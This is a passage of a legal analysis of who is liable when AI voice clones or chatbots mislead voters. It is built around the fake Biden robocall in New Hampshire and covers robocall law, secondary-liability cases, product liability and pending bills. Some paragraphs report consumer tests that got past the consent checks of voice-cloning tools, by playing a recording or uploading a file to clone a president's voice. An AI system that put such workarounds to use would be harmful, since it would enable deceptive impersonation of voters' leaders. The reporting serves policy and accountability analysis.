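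Most of the companies' obligations involve checking clients and their messages. They must staff a compliance team from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. Central Time and train employees to recognise deceptive messages. A client must sign a statement for each caller ID it wants to use, and software must confirm that the client who signed is the one using the number. An employee must then listen to the recording and approve or reject the campaign. If the review finds spoofed numbers or an intimidating message, the companies must cancel the contract without a refund, refuse the client's future business and alert the authorities. The court can punish a breach as contempt.

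The plaintiffs had asked for an order making the phone companies adopt such policies, according to the League of Women Voters, and they obtained one covering these two. Checks like these would probably have stopped Kramer, because he could not easily have signed for the use of Sullivan's number, and an employee would have had to approve a recording of the president telling Democrats not to vote.

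An AI company would struggle to copy the arrangement exactly. A robocall firm can review each campaign because one recording goes to thousands of people, but a voice-cloning service handles many short scripts, most of them unrelated to elections. It could screen scripts automatically and send a few to a person, such as those that combine a politician's voice with an election date. The objection that a filter cannot tell a fraudster from a satirist would still apply, although a human reviewer could at least ask the customer what the recording was for.

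### AI voices and the need for consent

The New Hampshire message was a recording, so the TCPA covered it whether or not AI had made the voice. The FCC still used the episode to settle whether AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the act. In February 2024 it ruled unanimously that they are, as a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general had asked, according to State AG Report's *Don't Call Me (Auto), Mr. Roboto*.

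The ruling matters most for live conversations between voters and AI systems, which involve no recording, so callers might otherwise have argued that the act did not apply. The act places obligations on whoever makes the call, not on the company that supplies the voice. The consumer group Public Citizen welcomed the ruling but warned in *FCC Bans Deepfake Robocalls But Can't Solve the Larger Problem* that it would not be enough to safeguard elections. EPIC, a privacy group, has asked the FCC for special rules requiring callers to get explicit consent before using interactive AI or a clone of a particular person's voice.

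FCC rulings on the TCPA now carry less weight than they did when McAuliffe wrote his order. NCLC's *Top Six TCPA/Robocall Developments* describes *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a case about whether trial courts must accept the agency's interpretations of the act. In June 2025, three months after the New Hampshire order, the Supreme Court held that they need not. A judge relying on the text alone would probably still find a cloned voice "artificial", but it is less certain that the judge would read "initiate" broadly enough to cover a company that knowingly let a client misuse its platform.

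The consent rule may also narrow if the FCC grants the Club for Growth's petition to waive it for prerecorded or AI-voiced political calls to cellphones. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) lists the conditions the group offered in August 2026, which already apply to landlines: no more than three calls to a line in 30 days, an automated opt-out and a do-not-call list. Any political caller could use the exemption.

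The group says the present rule chills political speech and AI calls would help campaigns reach voters in more languages. It points out that the FCC already exempts calls about package deliveries. Swenson (2026) reported in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* that Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the agency's three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Swenson the change could weaken a major deterrent. The petition was still pending on October 20, two weeks before the midterms, and searches found no later decision.

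If the FCC removed the consent requirement for AI-voiced calls, the laws against fraud and voter intimidation would still apply, but the change would affect what a company has to know to be liable. At present, a platform that knows its client is making AI-voiced calls to strangers' cellphones knows the client is breaking the law, whatever the calls contain. Without the requirement, a plaintiff would have to show that the platform knew of something else unlawful, such as a missing opt-out or an intimidating message.

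### The Supreme Court's limits on liability for helpers

Secondary liability is responsibility for helping or enabling another person's wrong. The Supreme Court has narrowed it in two recent cases that technology companies won.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an Islamic State gunman's killing of 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub on New Year's Day 2017. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal law that covers people who knowingly give substantial assistance to terrorism. They said the companies had known for years that the group was using their services to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to remove it.

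The court ruled unanimously for the companies, holding that a helper is liable only if it takes a "conscious, voluntary, and culpable" part in the wrong. The companies had offered the group the same services they offered everyone, and their recommendation software had treated its posts like any others. Their failure to remove the posts did not amount to taking part in the attack. The justices compared them to mobile-phone companies, which would not normally be considered responsible for drug deals arranged over their networks.

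The Supreme Court kept the knowledge-and-involvement test. It drew on *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a federal appeals court held a woman liable after the burglar she lived with killed a man during a break-in. She had never gone on a burglary, but she had kept the accounts for his stolen goods for years. The Supreme Court treated knowledge and assistance as a sliding scale, so a defendant who gives a lot of help may be liable with less knowledge, and one who knows more may be liable for less help.

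*Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, which the Supreme Court decided on March 25, 2026, is less favorable to plaintiffs. Cox provides internet access to millions of homes, and some of its subscribers pirated music. The record companies relied on more than 163,000 infringement notices to argue that Cox had knowingly kept repeat offenders as paying customers, though it cut off people who failed to pay their bills. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026).

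The Supreme Court reversed the finding that Cox was liable. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* quotes the opinion's rule that a provider is liable for a user's infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Cox had done neither, and knowing about the infringement was not enough on its own.

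All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but only seven joined the majority opinion. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed only with the result (Schmitz, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment, et al*, 2026). Sotomayor wrote that other forms of secondary liability should remain possible (AIPLA, *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music*, 2026). The law firm Knobbe Martens expects that the decision may also affect generative AI services (*The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability*).

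Neither case directly governs a suppressive robocall, because *Taamneh* interpreted a terrorism statute and *Cox* concerned copyright. A plaintiff would also stress that under the FCC's 2015 test, a company that is deeply enough involved in a call counts as having initiated it, so it is liable for its own violation rather than someone else's.

A defendant would answer that liability for "knowingly allowing" a client to misuse a platform is a form of secondary liability, which Congress never put in the TCPA. *Cox*, decided nearly a year after McAuliffe's order, strengthened this argument. *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank of Denver* (1994), a securities fraud case, also supports it. There the Supreme Court refused to let private plaintiffs sue those who had merely aided a violation, because the statute, like Section 11(b), did not mention aiding.

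### A developer that only sold access

ElevenLabs appears to have only sold access to its software, and a developer in that position is very unlikely to be liable as a helper. It did not place the calls or choose who received them, so its part resembles the minor role in a causal chain that the FCC's 2013 ruling excludes. Liability is also unlikely under *Taamneh*, because ElevenLabs gave the customer the same service it gave everyone else, and under *Cox*, because it neither encouraged the wrong nor built a product for it.

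Someone at Voice Broadcasting allegedly knew what the message said, improved it and knew which state's voters would hear it. Nothing like that is known about anyone at ElevenLabs.

The answer would change if the developer had designed or advertised its product for deception. A company that sold ready-made voice clones of serving politicians, along with voter lists and a tool for faking caller ID, could hardly call itself a neutral supplier. Even the rule in *Cox* would cover a service tailored to wrongdoing.

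It is less clear whether a company knowingly helped when only an automatic check detected the problem. Many AI companies run such checks on customers' requests. If a check labelled a script as probable voter deception and the system produced the audio anyway, a plaintiff would argue that the company knew. The company would reply that it didn't know, because nobody had read the label. A court that accepted the plaintiff's argument could discourage companies from running the checks.

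### A developer that ignored a warning

Suppose Sullivan had learned of the recording a week early, sent it to the voice company with the account name, and asked it to act. Suppose also that the company did nothing, and the customer made ten more versions.

The robocall cases favour liability for companies that knowingly help. Smartbiz kept connecting calls after about 250 notices, which was enough for a court to let the claim proceed. In *Cox*, however, an internet provider was not liable despite more than 163,000 notices. Both companies kept serving customers after repeated warnings, so what they knew does not easily explain the different outcomes. The outcomes differed mainly because different laws applied. The TCPA forbids placing certain calls, and Smartbiz was helping to place them.

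The TCPA is a poor fit for a claim against a voice company, because the company supplies an audio file and does not place the call, however many warnings it ignores. Under Section 11(b), a court would have to find that the company itself attempted to intimidate voters, or else read liability for helpers into the statute. State common law is probably more promising, because many states hold a person liable for knowingly giving substantial help to another's wrong. The plaintiff would still need to show that Kramer's message was a wrong under that state's law, and the company would cite *Taamneh* in its defence.

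The moral case for liability is much stronger than the legal one. An internet provider such as Cox may disconnect a whole household over one person's downloads if it cuts off a subscriber. A voice company can close one account, as ElevenLabs reportedly did after tracing the Biden audio, and the customer loses only the ability to clone voices there. The company also makes each new recording on its own servers, whereas Cox only carried files from elsewhere.

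Critics of the knowledge test object that it rewards companies for not looking. Voice Broadcasting got into trouble partly because someone there noticed a missing opt-out. The doctrine of wilful blindness partly addresses this problem by treating people as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. But it does not cover a company that never suspected anything because it had no process for reading complaints. Legislators could close that gap by requiring companies to accept and answer reports of election deception, so that leaving a report unanswered would itself be a violation.

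### A developer whose AI agent placed the calls

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions itself, such as choosing numbers, dialling them and talking to whoever answers. If an agent had run the New Hampshire campaign, it could have done the work of Carpenter and Voice Broadcasting, and its developer might have supplied both the voice and the means of placing the calls.

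Software cannot be a defendant, so a court has to attribute its actions to somebody. The FCC faced a similar question in 2015, when it ruled on who was the sender of text messages sent through phone apps. One app, Glide, automatically texted invitations to everyone in a new user's contact list, with little or no obvious control by the user, so the FCC treated Glide as the sender. Users of another app, TextMe, had to decide to send invitations, choose the recipients and press a button, so the FCC treated the users as the senders.

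By that reasoning, a user who writes the script, uploads the list and tells an agent to begin initiates the calls. The developer becomes more exposed to liability as the agent makes more of those choices. If a user asks only for "fewer Democratic votes on Tuesday" and the agent chooses to use a faked voice, finds the numbers and dials them over the developer's own phone service, the developer looks a lot like Glide.

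Courts have begun to consider similar questions outside elections. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screened applications for employers. She reasoned that Workday could count as the employers' agent because its software allegedly took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. By contrast, she reasoned, a company that only supplied a spreadsheet would not be an agent. The same year, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong refund advice from its website's chatbot and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision addressed the liability of the deployer, not the developer.

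AI agents make the knowledge part of the test much harder to apply. An employee's knowledge normally counts as the employer's, which is why it mattered that someone at Voice Broadcasting knew how the recording ended. If an AI agent had noticed the missing opt-out and written the extra sentence, it is unclear whether anyone would have known about it in the legal sense. Treating the agent's knowledge like an employee's would make the developer or deployer liable for many things that no person there knew about, but not doing so would let a company avoid having legal knowledge by replacing its staff with software.

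The knowledge test does not help a voter whom an agent misleads by accident. Suppose a campaign's supporters consent to AI calls, and the agent it sets up to remind them to vote gives some of them the wrong date. The TCPA's consent rule does not help these voters because they agreed to the calls. Neither the campaign nor the developer knew about the mistake, so neither knowingly took part in a wrong. The voters would have to argue that the agent was defective.

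## The view that developers should be liable for a defective product

Product liability concerns the condition of the thing sold, so a voter who sues over a defective AI system would not have to show that anyone meant harm or knew of the defect. When a ladder collapses, for example, the injured person has to prove that the ladder was defective and that the defect caused the fall.

People who want to apply product liability law to AI argue that the developer is best placed to make a system safer, profits from it, and can spread the cost of injuries over all its customers. American judges gave much the same reasons when they widened liability for cars and household goods in the twentieth century. But those judges had in mind physical objects that injure people, whereas a false voting instruction is information that deprives someone of a vote.

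Courts recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a fault in a single unit, such as a ladder with a missing bolt. A design defect is a fault in the plan, so every unit has it. A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning. Software customers generally get the same code, so claims against AI developers mostly concern design and warnings. Plaintiffs usually add a claim for negligence.

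### Whether an AI system is a product

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Courts may also treat other things, such as electricity, as products if people buy and use them in a similar way, but they generally refuse to treat ideas and information as products.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate the wrong ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable, because the claim concerned the book's ideas and expression. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products. The judges accepted that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, and suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might be another example.

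A chatbot that gives the wrong registration deadline could be classed with either the mushroom book or the faulty compass. It resembles the book because the voter reads what it says and believes it, and it resembles the compass because the voter asked for a specific fact and got a wrong answer.

The closest ruling on an AI system is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbots, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had grown deeply attached to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. The company argued that product liability law did not apply because its app was a service.

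Judge Conway held that the app was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims about defects in the app, but not her claims about ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of an age check, the lack of a way to exclude indecent content, and programming that made the chatbots imitate human mannerisms. The harmful conversations still mattered because, in Conway's view, those design choices had made them possible. She drew on a Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the Lyft app for distracting the driver, and the court treated that app as a product.

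Conway's reasons for not treating the chatbot's output as speech at that stage are also relevant to voting. The company had compared its chatbots to characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained why words generated by a language model express anything. Conway cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked in a 2024 case whether any human makes an expressive choice when an AI model selects which posts to remove. By that reasoning, a voter who got the wrong date from a chatbot could argue that nobody chose to express it.

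The ruling has limited authority. Conway took Garcia's allegations as true, as McAuliffe did with the claims against the robocall companies, and she refused to let the defendants appeal early, according to the National Law Review. No appeals court reviewed her reasoning, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the case, as JURIST reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

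Other defendants still dispute that product liability applies to chatbots. Google argued in May 2026, in a different suit over a suicide, that the doctrine does not fit chatbots' changing outputs, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

A claim against a voice-cloning company fits Conway's division fairly well. The tool's lack of a consent check for the speaker is a feature of the tool, much like the lack of an age check, and exists whatever script the customer types. It also would not matter that the voters had never dealt with the company. In Florida, for example, strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness, covers bystanders whom a defective product foreseeably injures.

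### Testing the design of a voice-cloning tool

Many courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, an approach called the risk-utility test. They often also require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design, a practical change that would have reduced the danger without spoiling the product.

Judge Learned Hand expressed a similar idea as a formula in 1947. A person is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) times the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. The New Hampshire court awarded $2,500 per voter before tripling the sums. One such award for each of the 9,581 calls would total about $24 million. If a voice service without safeguards had a 1% chance each year of producing a campaign like that, a safeguard that reliably prevented it would be worth about $240,000 a year.

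The probability in that example is invented, and the $2,500 is the amount a statute sets for unlawful calls, not the value of a vote. Courts have no agreed dollar value for a lost vote, so a developer and a voter could use different values in the same calculation and reach opposite conclusions.

A voter who sued over the Biden audio would probably propose some combination of these changes:

- a consent check, in which the speaker records a set statement and the software confirms both the words and the voice;
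- a list of blocked voices, so that the tool rejects any recording of a leading politician;
- a watermark, a hidden signal in the audio that identifies it as AI-generated.

The watermark would have helped least, because it would not have stopped the calls and the phone network might have degraded it. A consent check would have been an obstacle, since Carpenter had no way to get the president to read a statement. The blocked list would have been the most direct remedy, but it would also stop some satire, and a politician who had lost the ability to speak might need an exception.

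Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025) concluded that four of the six companies it assessed had not taken basic steps to prevent unauthorised cloning. When testers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked them only to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to do so, according to IT Brew (2025).

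The safeguards at the two stricter companies also had weaknesses. Resemble AI required the speaker to record in real time, but the testers got around this by playing a recording from a computer. NBC Miami reported that a determined person could fake the specific consent statement Descript required by first cloning the voice on another service. ElevenLabs charged $5 for a custom clone and Resemble AI $1, while the other four charged nothing.

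*Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), by the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, had tested politicians' voices, which that assessment did not include. The group tried to produce five false statements in the voices of eight American and European politicians with each of six tools, and judged 193 of the 240 attempts (80%) convincing. ElevenLabs blocked the voices of the American and British politicians but still cloned those of politicians from the European Union.

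ElevenLabs' block is useful evidence that an alternative design is practical. In federal court, a plaintiff may not use an improvement made after an injury to prove that the earlier design was defective, but may use it to show that the improvement was feasible if the company disputes that.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which UCLA law students prepared for the group in July, describes a test of Speechify. The company's software can clone a voice from as little as five seconds of audio. The students found that Speechify gave the speaker a script to read but did not check whether the recording matched it, and that customers could skip this step by uploading an audio file. The students cloned Biden's voice from a speech and had it deliver the New Hampshire message. Voice cloning was available on a plan advertised at $19 a month, which, according to the complaint,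 the company bills a year at a time.

The complaint is an advocacy document about one company, and it does not report how many attempts succeeded and how many were refused. But one success is enough to show that Speechify did not reliably block Biden's voice two and a half years after the robocall. The group asks regulators to act under consumer-protection law, but it blames the company's "affirmative product design choices", so a private plaintiff could use much of the same evidence.

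The risk-utility argument looks strong against a voice service that has neither a working consent check nor a block on cloning leading politicians' voices, because these safeguards are practical and place little burden on honest customers. It is weaker against a developer that publishes its model for anyone to run, since a user could remove the safeguards, and wherever a refused customer could easily get the same clone from a competitor.

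### Warnings, care and foreseeable misuse

A failure-to-warn claim would achieve little against the developer of the software used to make the Biden audio. Kramer did not need a warning that a faked recording of the president could deceive voters, and the voters never saw the software's instructions. An audible notice at the start of every cloned recording would reach voters, but adding one would change the software's design.

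Warnings matter more when the voter is the user. A chatbot company could tell users that election dates vary by state and advise them to check with an election office. Conway explained in *Garcia* that, under Florida law, a plaintiff who did not read a warning, or who already knew the risk, cannot blame the harm on a missing or inadequate one. A developer with a prominent notice would therefore have a reasonable defence. A voter might reply that a general statement that the system "can make mistakes" does not warn that it might confuse last year's deadline with this year's.

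A negligence claim doesn't depend on whether the system counts as a product, because it concerns how the company behaved. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, even though the court was unwilling to extend product liability to social media. The plaintiff must first show that the company owed a duty of care. Conway found that Garcia had plausibly alleged one, because releasing the chatbot created a foreseeable risk that the defendants were in a position to control. A company that runs voice cloning on its own servers is in a similar position.

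Makers must also plan for misuse they can reasonably foresee. Carmakers, for example, have to consider what happens in a crash, though nobody buys a car to crash it. Even in January 2024, ElevenLabs would have struggled to argue that a faked politician's voice was unforeseeable, because its own rules already covered when customers could clone politicians' voices. That defence has become less plausible since. In 2025 an impersonator faked the voice of Secretary of State Marco Rubio, and Consumer Reports cited the episode in *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* when it asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate voice-cloning companies.

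Developers reply that foreseeing a type of misuse is different from foreseeing a particular customer's crime. OpenAI made that argument in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack. Any suit over a robocall faces a separate obstacle, because a deliberate crime by someone else may break the chain of causation.

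### When a chatbot makes the mistake

Product liability matters most when a chatbot gets a voting rule wrong by accident, because no criminal has misused it and nobody is liable under theories that require intent or knowledge. How often chatbots make such mistakes is therefore important.

In *Seeking Reliable Election Information? Don't Trust AI* (2024), the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between journalists and academics, tested five models that were leading at the time but are now obsolete on 26 questions that voters might ask. Experts, including election officials, rated about half of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. The testers used the interfaces meant for software developers rather than the public apps, and some companies objected that ordinary users would have seen different answers.

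The audit that Bode and Groome described in 2026 was much more favourable, with most answers on voting logistics 92 to 95% accurate. The two results are not directly comparable because the questions and scoring differed. At the 2026 audit's rates, if a million people each asked one such question, 50,000 to 80,000 would get an answer containing an error. Many errors would be harmless, such as an outdated phone number, but a wrong deadline could keep someone from voting.

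The obvious alternative design is for the chatbot to decline the question and send the person to an official page, as civil-society groups requested in their June letter to AI companies. That would remove nearly all the wrong answers, but also the 920,000 or more that were right. The loss is smaller than it sounds because the official page should contain the same information, but some people would not follow the link, and others would struggle with an official site that is confusing or not in their language. A chatbot that looked up the official page and quoted it might be better still, if it found the right one.

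A court could reasonably find that a chatbot was badly designed if it answered questions about election deadlines from memory when it could have checked an official source. The plaintiff would need to base the claim on that failure to check, which concerns how the product worked. A claim based on the answer being false would concern information, as in the mushroom case.

A campaign may build its chatbot on another company's model, in which case that company might also be liable. In *Garcia*, Google faced a claim as the maker of a component. Conway let the claim proceed because Google had allegedly contributed its own technology and taken a substantial part in building it into the app. She said that merely making similar technology public would not be enough. By that standard, a company that sold a campaign ordinary access to its model would be liable if the model itself was defective, but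 not simply because the campaign misused it.

The nature of the harm is a greater obstacle. Strict product liability traditionally compensates people for physical injury, property damage, and the losses that follow from these, such as lost wages. Negligence law is also cautious about purely intangible harm. A vote is valuable, but losing one is neither a bodily injury nor property damage, so the claim could fail even if the voter proved the defect and the missed deadline.

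### The state suits against OpenAI

In June 2026 Florida became the first of nine states that year to sue OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) calls ChatGPT a product and accuses OpenAI of negligence, defective design and failure to warn, among other wrongs. It also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant.

Florida argues that ChatGPT's design is defective on three grounds: it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, its risks outweigh its benefits, and OpenAI could have adopted a reasonable alternative design. The proposed alternative is vague, amounting to a chatbot without the harmful features from a company that had listened to its own safety researchers. A voter could propose a much more precise alternative, such as a chatbot that links to the state election office.

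Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety. The harms they describe include suicide, violence, delusions, dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice and the collection of children's data. None involves voting. Florida's claims of defective design and failure to warn don't involve voting either; they concern self-harm, violence, addiction and cognitive decline.

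The part of the states' suits most relevant to elections is their attack on OpenAI's claims that ChatGPT is reliable. Florida says OpenAI's advertisements do not disclose that the chatbot can be wrong, and cites an international study in which AI assistants misrepresented the news in about 45% of answers. The study did not test voting questions, and it counted poor sourcing as well as factual errors. But if ChatGPT gave wrong election dates, a state could use them as evidence for the same argument. Florida's consumer-protection law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation and covers statements that are likely to mislead consumers. A state might therefore be able to sue over unreliable voting answers without finding anyone who lost their vote as a result.

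Private plaintiffs have also sued OpenAI in California. In February 2026, the Superior Court grouped many of those suits for joint handling in an order titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Despite its title, the order did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle the question by statute. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025 as S. 2937, and it is the bill that Reason attacked. It declares that AI systems are products and gives people four grounds for suing a developer in federal court:

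- the developer failed to take reasonable care over the design;
- it failed to take reasonable care over instructions or warnings;
- it made a specific promise about the product, and the product did not live up to it;
- the product was in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition when someone used it, or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way.

The plaintiff must also prove on each ground that the failure caused the harm. The last ground is strict liability, so a developer could be liable even if it had exercised "all possible care". The reference to foreseeable misuse would fit a claim over voice cloning.

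Several of the bill's provisions favour plaintiffs. It defines "design" to include unexpected behaviour and the choice of training data, so a developer could not avoid liability by saying it never intended its chatbot to invent dates. A plaintiff would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, but not if the existing design was "manifestly unreasonable". A court could also infer a defect from the circumstances if the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. This would help voters, who cannot inspect a model. Terms of service that waived these rights would be unenforceable.

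The defence-side Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) objected that the bill's findings rely on chatbot cases in which no court had yet established liability. It also noted that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects.

The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system for personal or commercial purposes, so the term would cover Carpenter as well as a campaign with a chatbot. Deployers are liable as if they were the developer if they substantially modify the system, or if they intentionally misuse it and the misuse causes the harm. They may also be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and can then try to recover the money from the developer. Otherwise, if the developer is in the case and able to pay, the court must dismiss the deployer on request.

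These rules would leave a gap in elections. Suppose a campaign typed the wrong polling date into its chatbot's instructions by mistake. This would hardly be a substantial modification, because the bill limits that term to changes that the developer did not authorise or anticipate and that alter the system's purpose or function. It would not be intentional misuse either. Since the developer's model would have worked properly, a misled voter would have no claim under the bill against the campaign or the developer. State law might still help, because the bill displaces it only where the two conflict.

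The U.S. Attorney General, any state attorney general, individuals and classes of individuals could sue, generally within four years of discovering the harm and its cause. Only the U.S. Attorney General could seek civil penalties. The list does not include organisations such as the League of Women Voters, so they could help voters with a case but probably could not bring their own.

The bill defines harm more broadly than traditional product law does. Its definition covers property damage, physical injury, financial or reputational injury, and emotional distress, but does not mention voting. Voters could most plausibly rely on the phrase "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person". An AI imitation of a president used to trick people into staying at home might well meet that description. An accidental error about a deadline probably would not,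 although the voter it misled might have nobody else to sue.

Under the bill's definition, the three voters who sued in New Hampshire would have weaker claims than Kathy Sullivan or Biden, because all three recognised the fake and voted. Sullivan could allege distress, and Biden could allege damage to his reputation. Congress could cover lost votes by adding a few words to the definition.

The federal bill has shown little sign of advancing. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists it as still with the Senate Judiciary Committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. In February, an Illinois state senator introduced a similar bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026). Like the federal bill, it would hold deployers liable as developers if they substantially changed a product or intentionally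 misused it.

### The European Union's directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, defines software as a product, a question American courts are still debating. Its preamble says that the law should treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products put on the market after that date. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence. They will also be able to presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. But the preamble also says that information is not a product, which could bring back the mushroom-book problem. The directive compensates individuals only for death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property, and the loss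 of personal data files. A European who missed an election because of a chatbot's mistake might therefore find the defect easier to prove than an American would, but still receive no compensation under the directive for the lost vote.

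## The view that new laws should set the duties

Under product liability law, judges decide what an AI company owes to voters one lawsuit at a time, and voters may get no compensation for a lost vote. Legislators could instead pass a statute that defines the unlawful messages, names the companies that must take precautions and says who may sue, so that developers would know their duties before releasing a product.

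Supporters of legislation argue that the current patchwork of laws serves nobody. Matthew Shapanka, a lawyer at the firm Covington, writes in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that, because there are no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states, campaigns, their vendors and AI developers have to deal with "outdated rules written for other problems". The New Hampshire case supports this, since the authorities and the plaintiffs had to use laws on caller ID, recorded voices and candidate impersonation.

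Companies have already promised some of what a statute might require. In February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden call, ElevenLabs and more than 20 other technology companies signed the AI Elections Accord, which commits them to "reasonable precautions" against deceptive AI election content. Chiacchiaro's survey of the law up to 2024, *Generative AI and Electoral Communications*, treats the accord as self-regulation. The accord's wording is close to what a court would require in a negligence case, but a voter cannot sue a company for breaking it.

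Some people want to go much further than the main federal bill on voter deception. Chiacchiaro cites an open letter from early 2024 signed by more than a thousand people, including several prominent AI researchers. They wanted companies that make or distribute AI tools for sound and images to be legally responsible when those tools made harmful deepfakes easy to produce.

### What the deceptive-practices bill would forbid

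Representative Jennifer McClellan, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Deceptive Practices and Voter Intimidation Prevention Act of 2025* in the U.S. House as H.R. 4894. The Senate version is S. 2912, and a summary on the bill-tracking site CongressDocket describes the same provisions.

The bill's findings show which messages its drafters had in mind. In 2006, Latino voters received letters in Spanish warning that immigrants could go to prison for voting, although naturalised citizens have the right to vote. Fliers in Black neighbourhoods in 2008 claimed that people with unpaid parking tickets could be arrested at the polls. In 2020, three million robocalls told people to stay home on election day. The findings also cite Douglass Mackey, who circulated the fake Clinton advertisement. A jury convicted him in 2023 of conspiring against voters' rights, but a federal appeals court reversed the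 conviction in 2025 because prosecutors had not proved a conspiracy. The bill would not require a conspiracy, so one person acting alone could break the law.

The central clause would apply to anyone, whether or not they hold public office, and to any means of communication. It covers a person who spreads certain information, causes someone else to spread it, or produces it intending that it be spread. A violation has four elements:

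- the information concerns the time, place or manner of holding a federal election, or who may vote in it, including penalties for voting and a voter's registration status;
- the person acts within 60 days before the election;
- the person knows that the information is materially false;
- the person intends to impede or prevent someone else from voting.

The window is easy to apply, but it leaves some lies out. For the election of November 3, 2026, it opened on September 4. Someone who posted a false rule about mail ballots in August and never repeated it would have been outside this clause, even if other people were still sharing the post in October. A separate clause with no window forbids intentionally hindering or preventing another person from voting or registering, for example by running a fake polling place.

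The New Hampshire call would have met the timing requirement, because Kramer sent it two days before the primary. The subject-matter requirement would have been harder to meet, because neither cloning the president's voice nor urging Democrats to stay home is on the list of forbidden topics. A plaintiff would have had to rely on the line about saving one's vote for November, which could count as false information about eligibility. Without that line, the call would probably have fallen outside the central clause, and a plaintiff would have had to argue that it intentionally interfered with voting.

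Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation could sue, but only for "preventive relief", meaning an injunction or similar order. The court could order the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees. The bill does not provide for damages, so a voter who had already missed the election would receive no compensation. Injunctions also take time to obtain, and Kramer's last call went out on a Sunday evening, leaving one working day before the primary. An order could still stop a campaign of texts or online advertisements that ran for weeks.

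Another provision might help voters more at short notice. If the U.S. Attorney General received a credible report of a violation, and state and local officials had not done enough to correct the lie, the Attorney General would have to publish accurate information. The correction would have to reach, as far as practicable, the people who had received the false message, and could not favour a candidate or party. Its value would depend on the Attorney General acting quickly and voters believing it.

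The criminal part of the bill carries a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. It repeats the tests of knowledge and intent, but its list of topics is shorter, covering the time and place of an election and who may vote, but not the manner of voting. This omission is odd because Mackey's fake advertisement lied about the manner of voting. A prosecutor in a similar case would have to argue that telling people to vote from home was a lie about the place. The criminal part also defines "election" by reference to the wrong subsections. Congress could easily fix both errors, but a defence lawyer would certainly notice them if they stayed in the bill.

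### Why an ordinary developer falls outside the bill

The civil part has its own clause on AI. Within the same 60 days, nobody may "use" an AI system to produce information on the listed topics if they intend to use it both to produce false information and to impede or prevent someone from voting.

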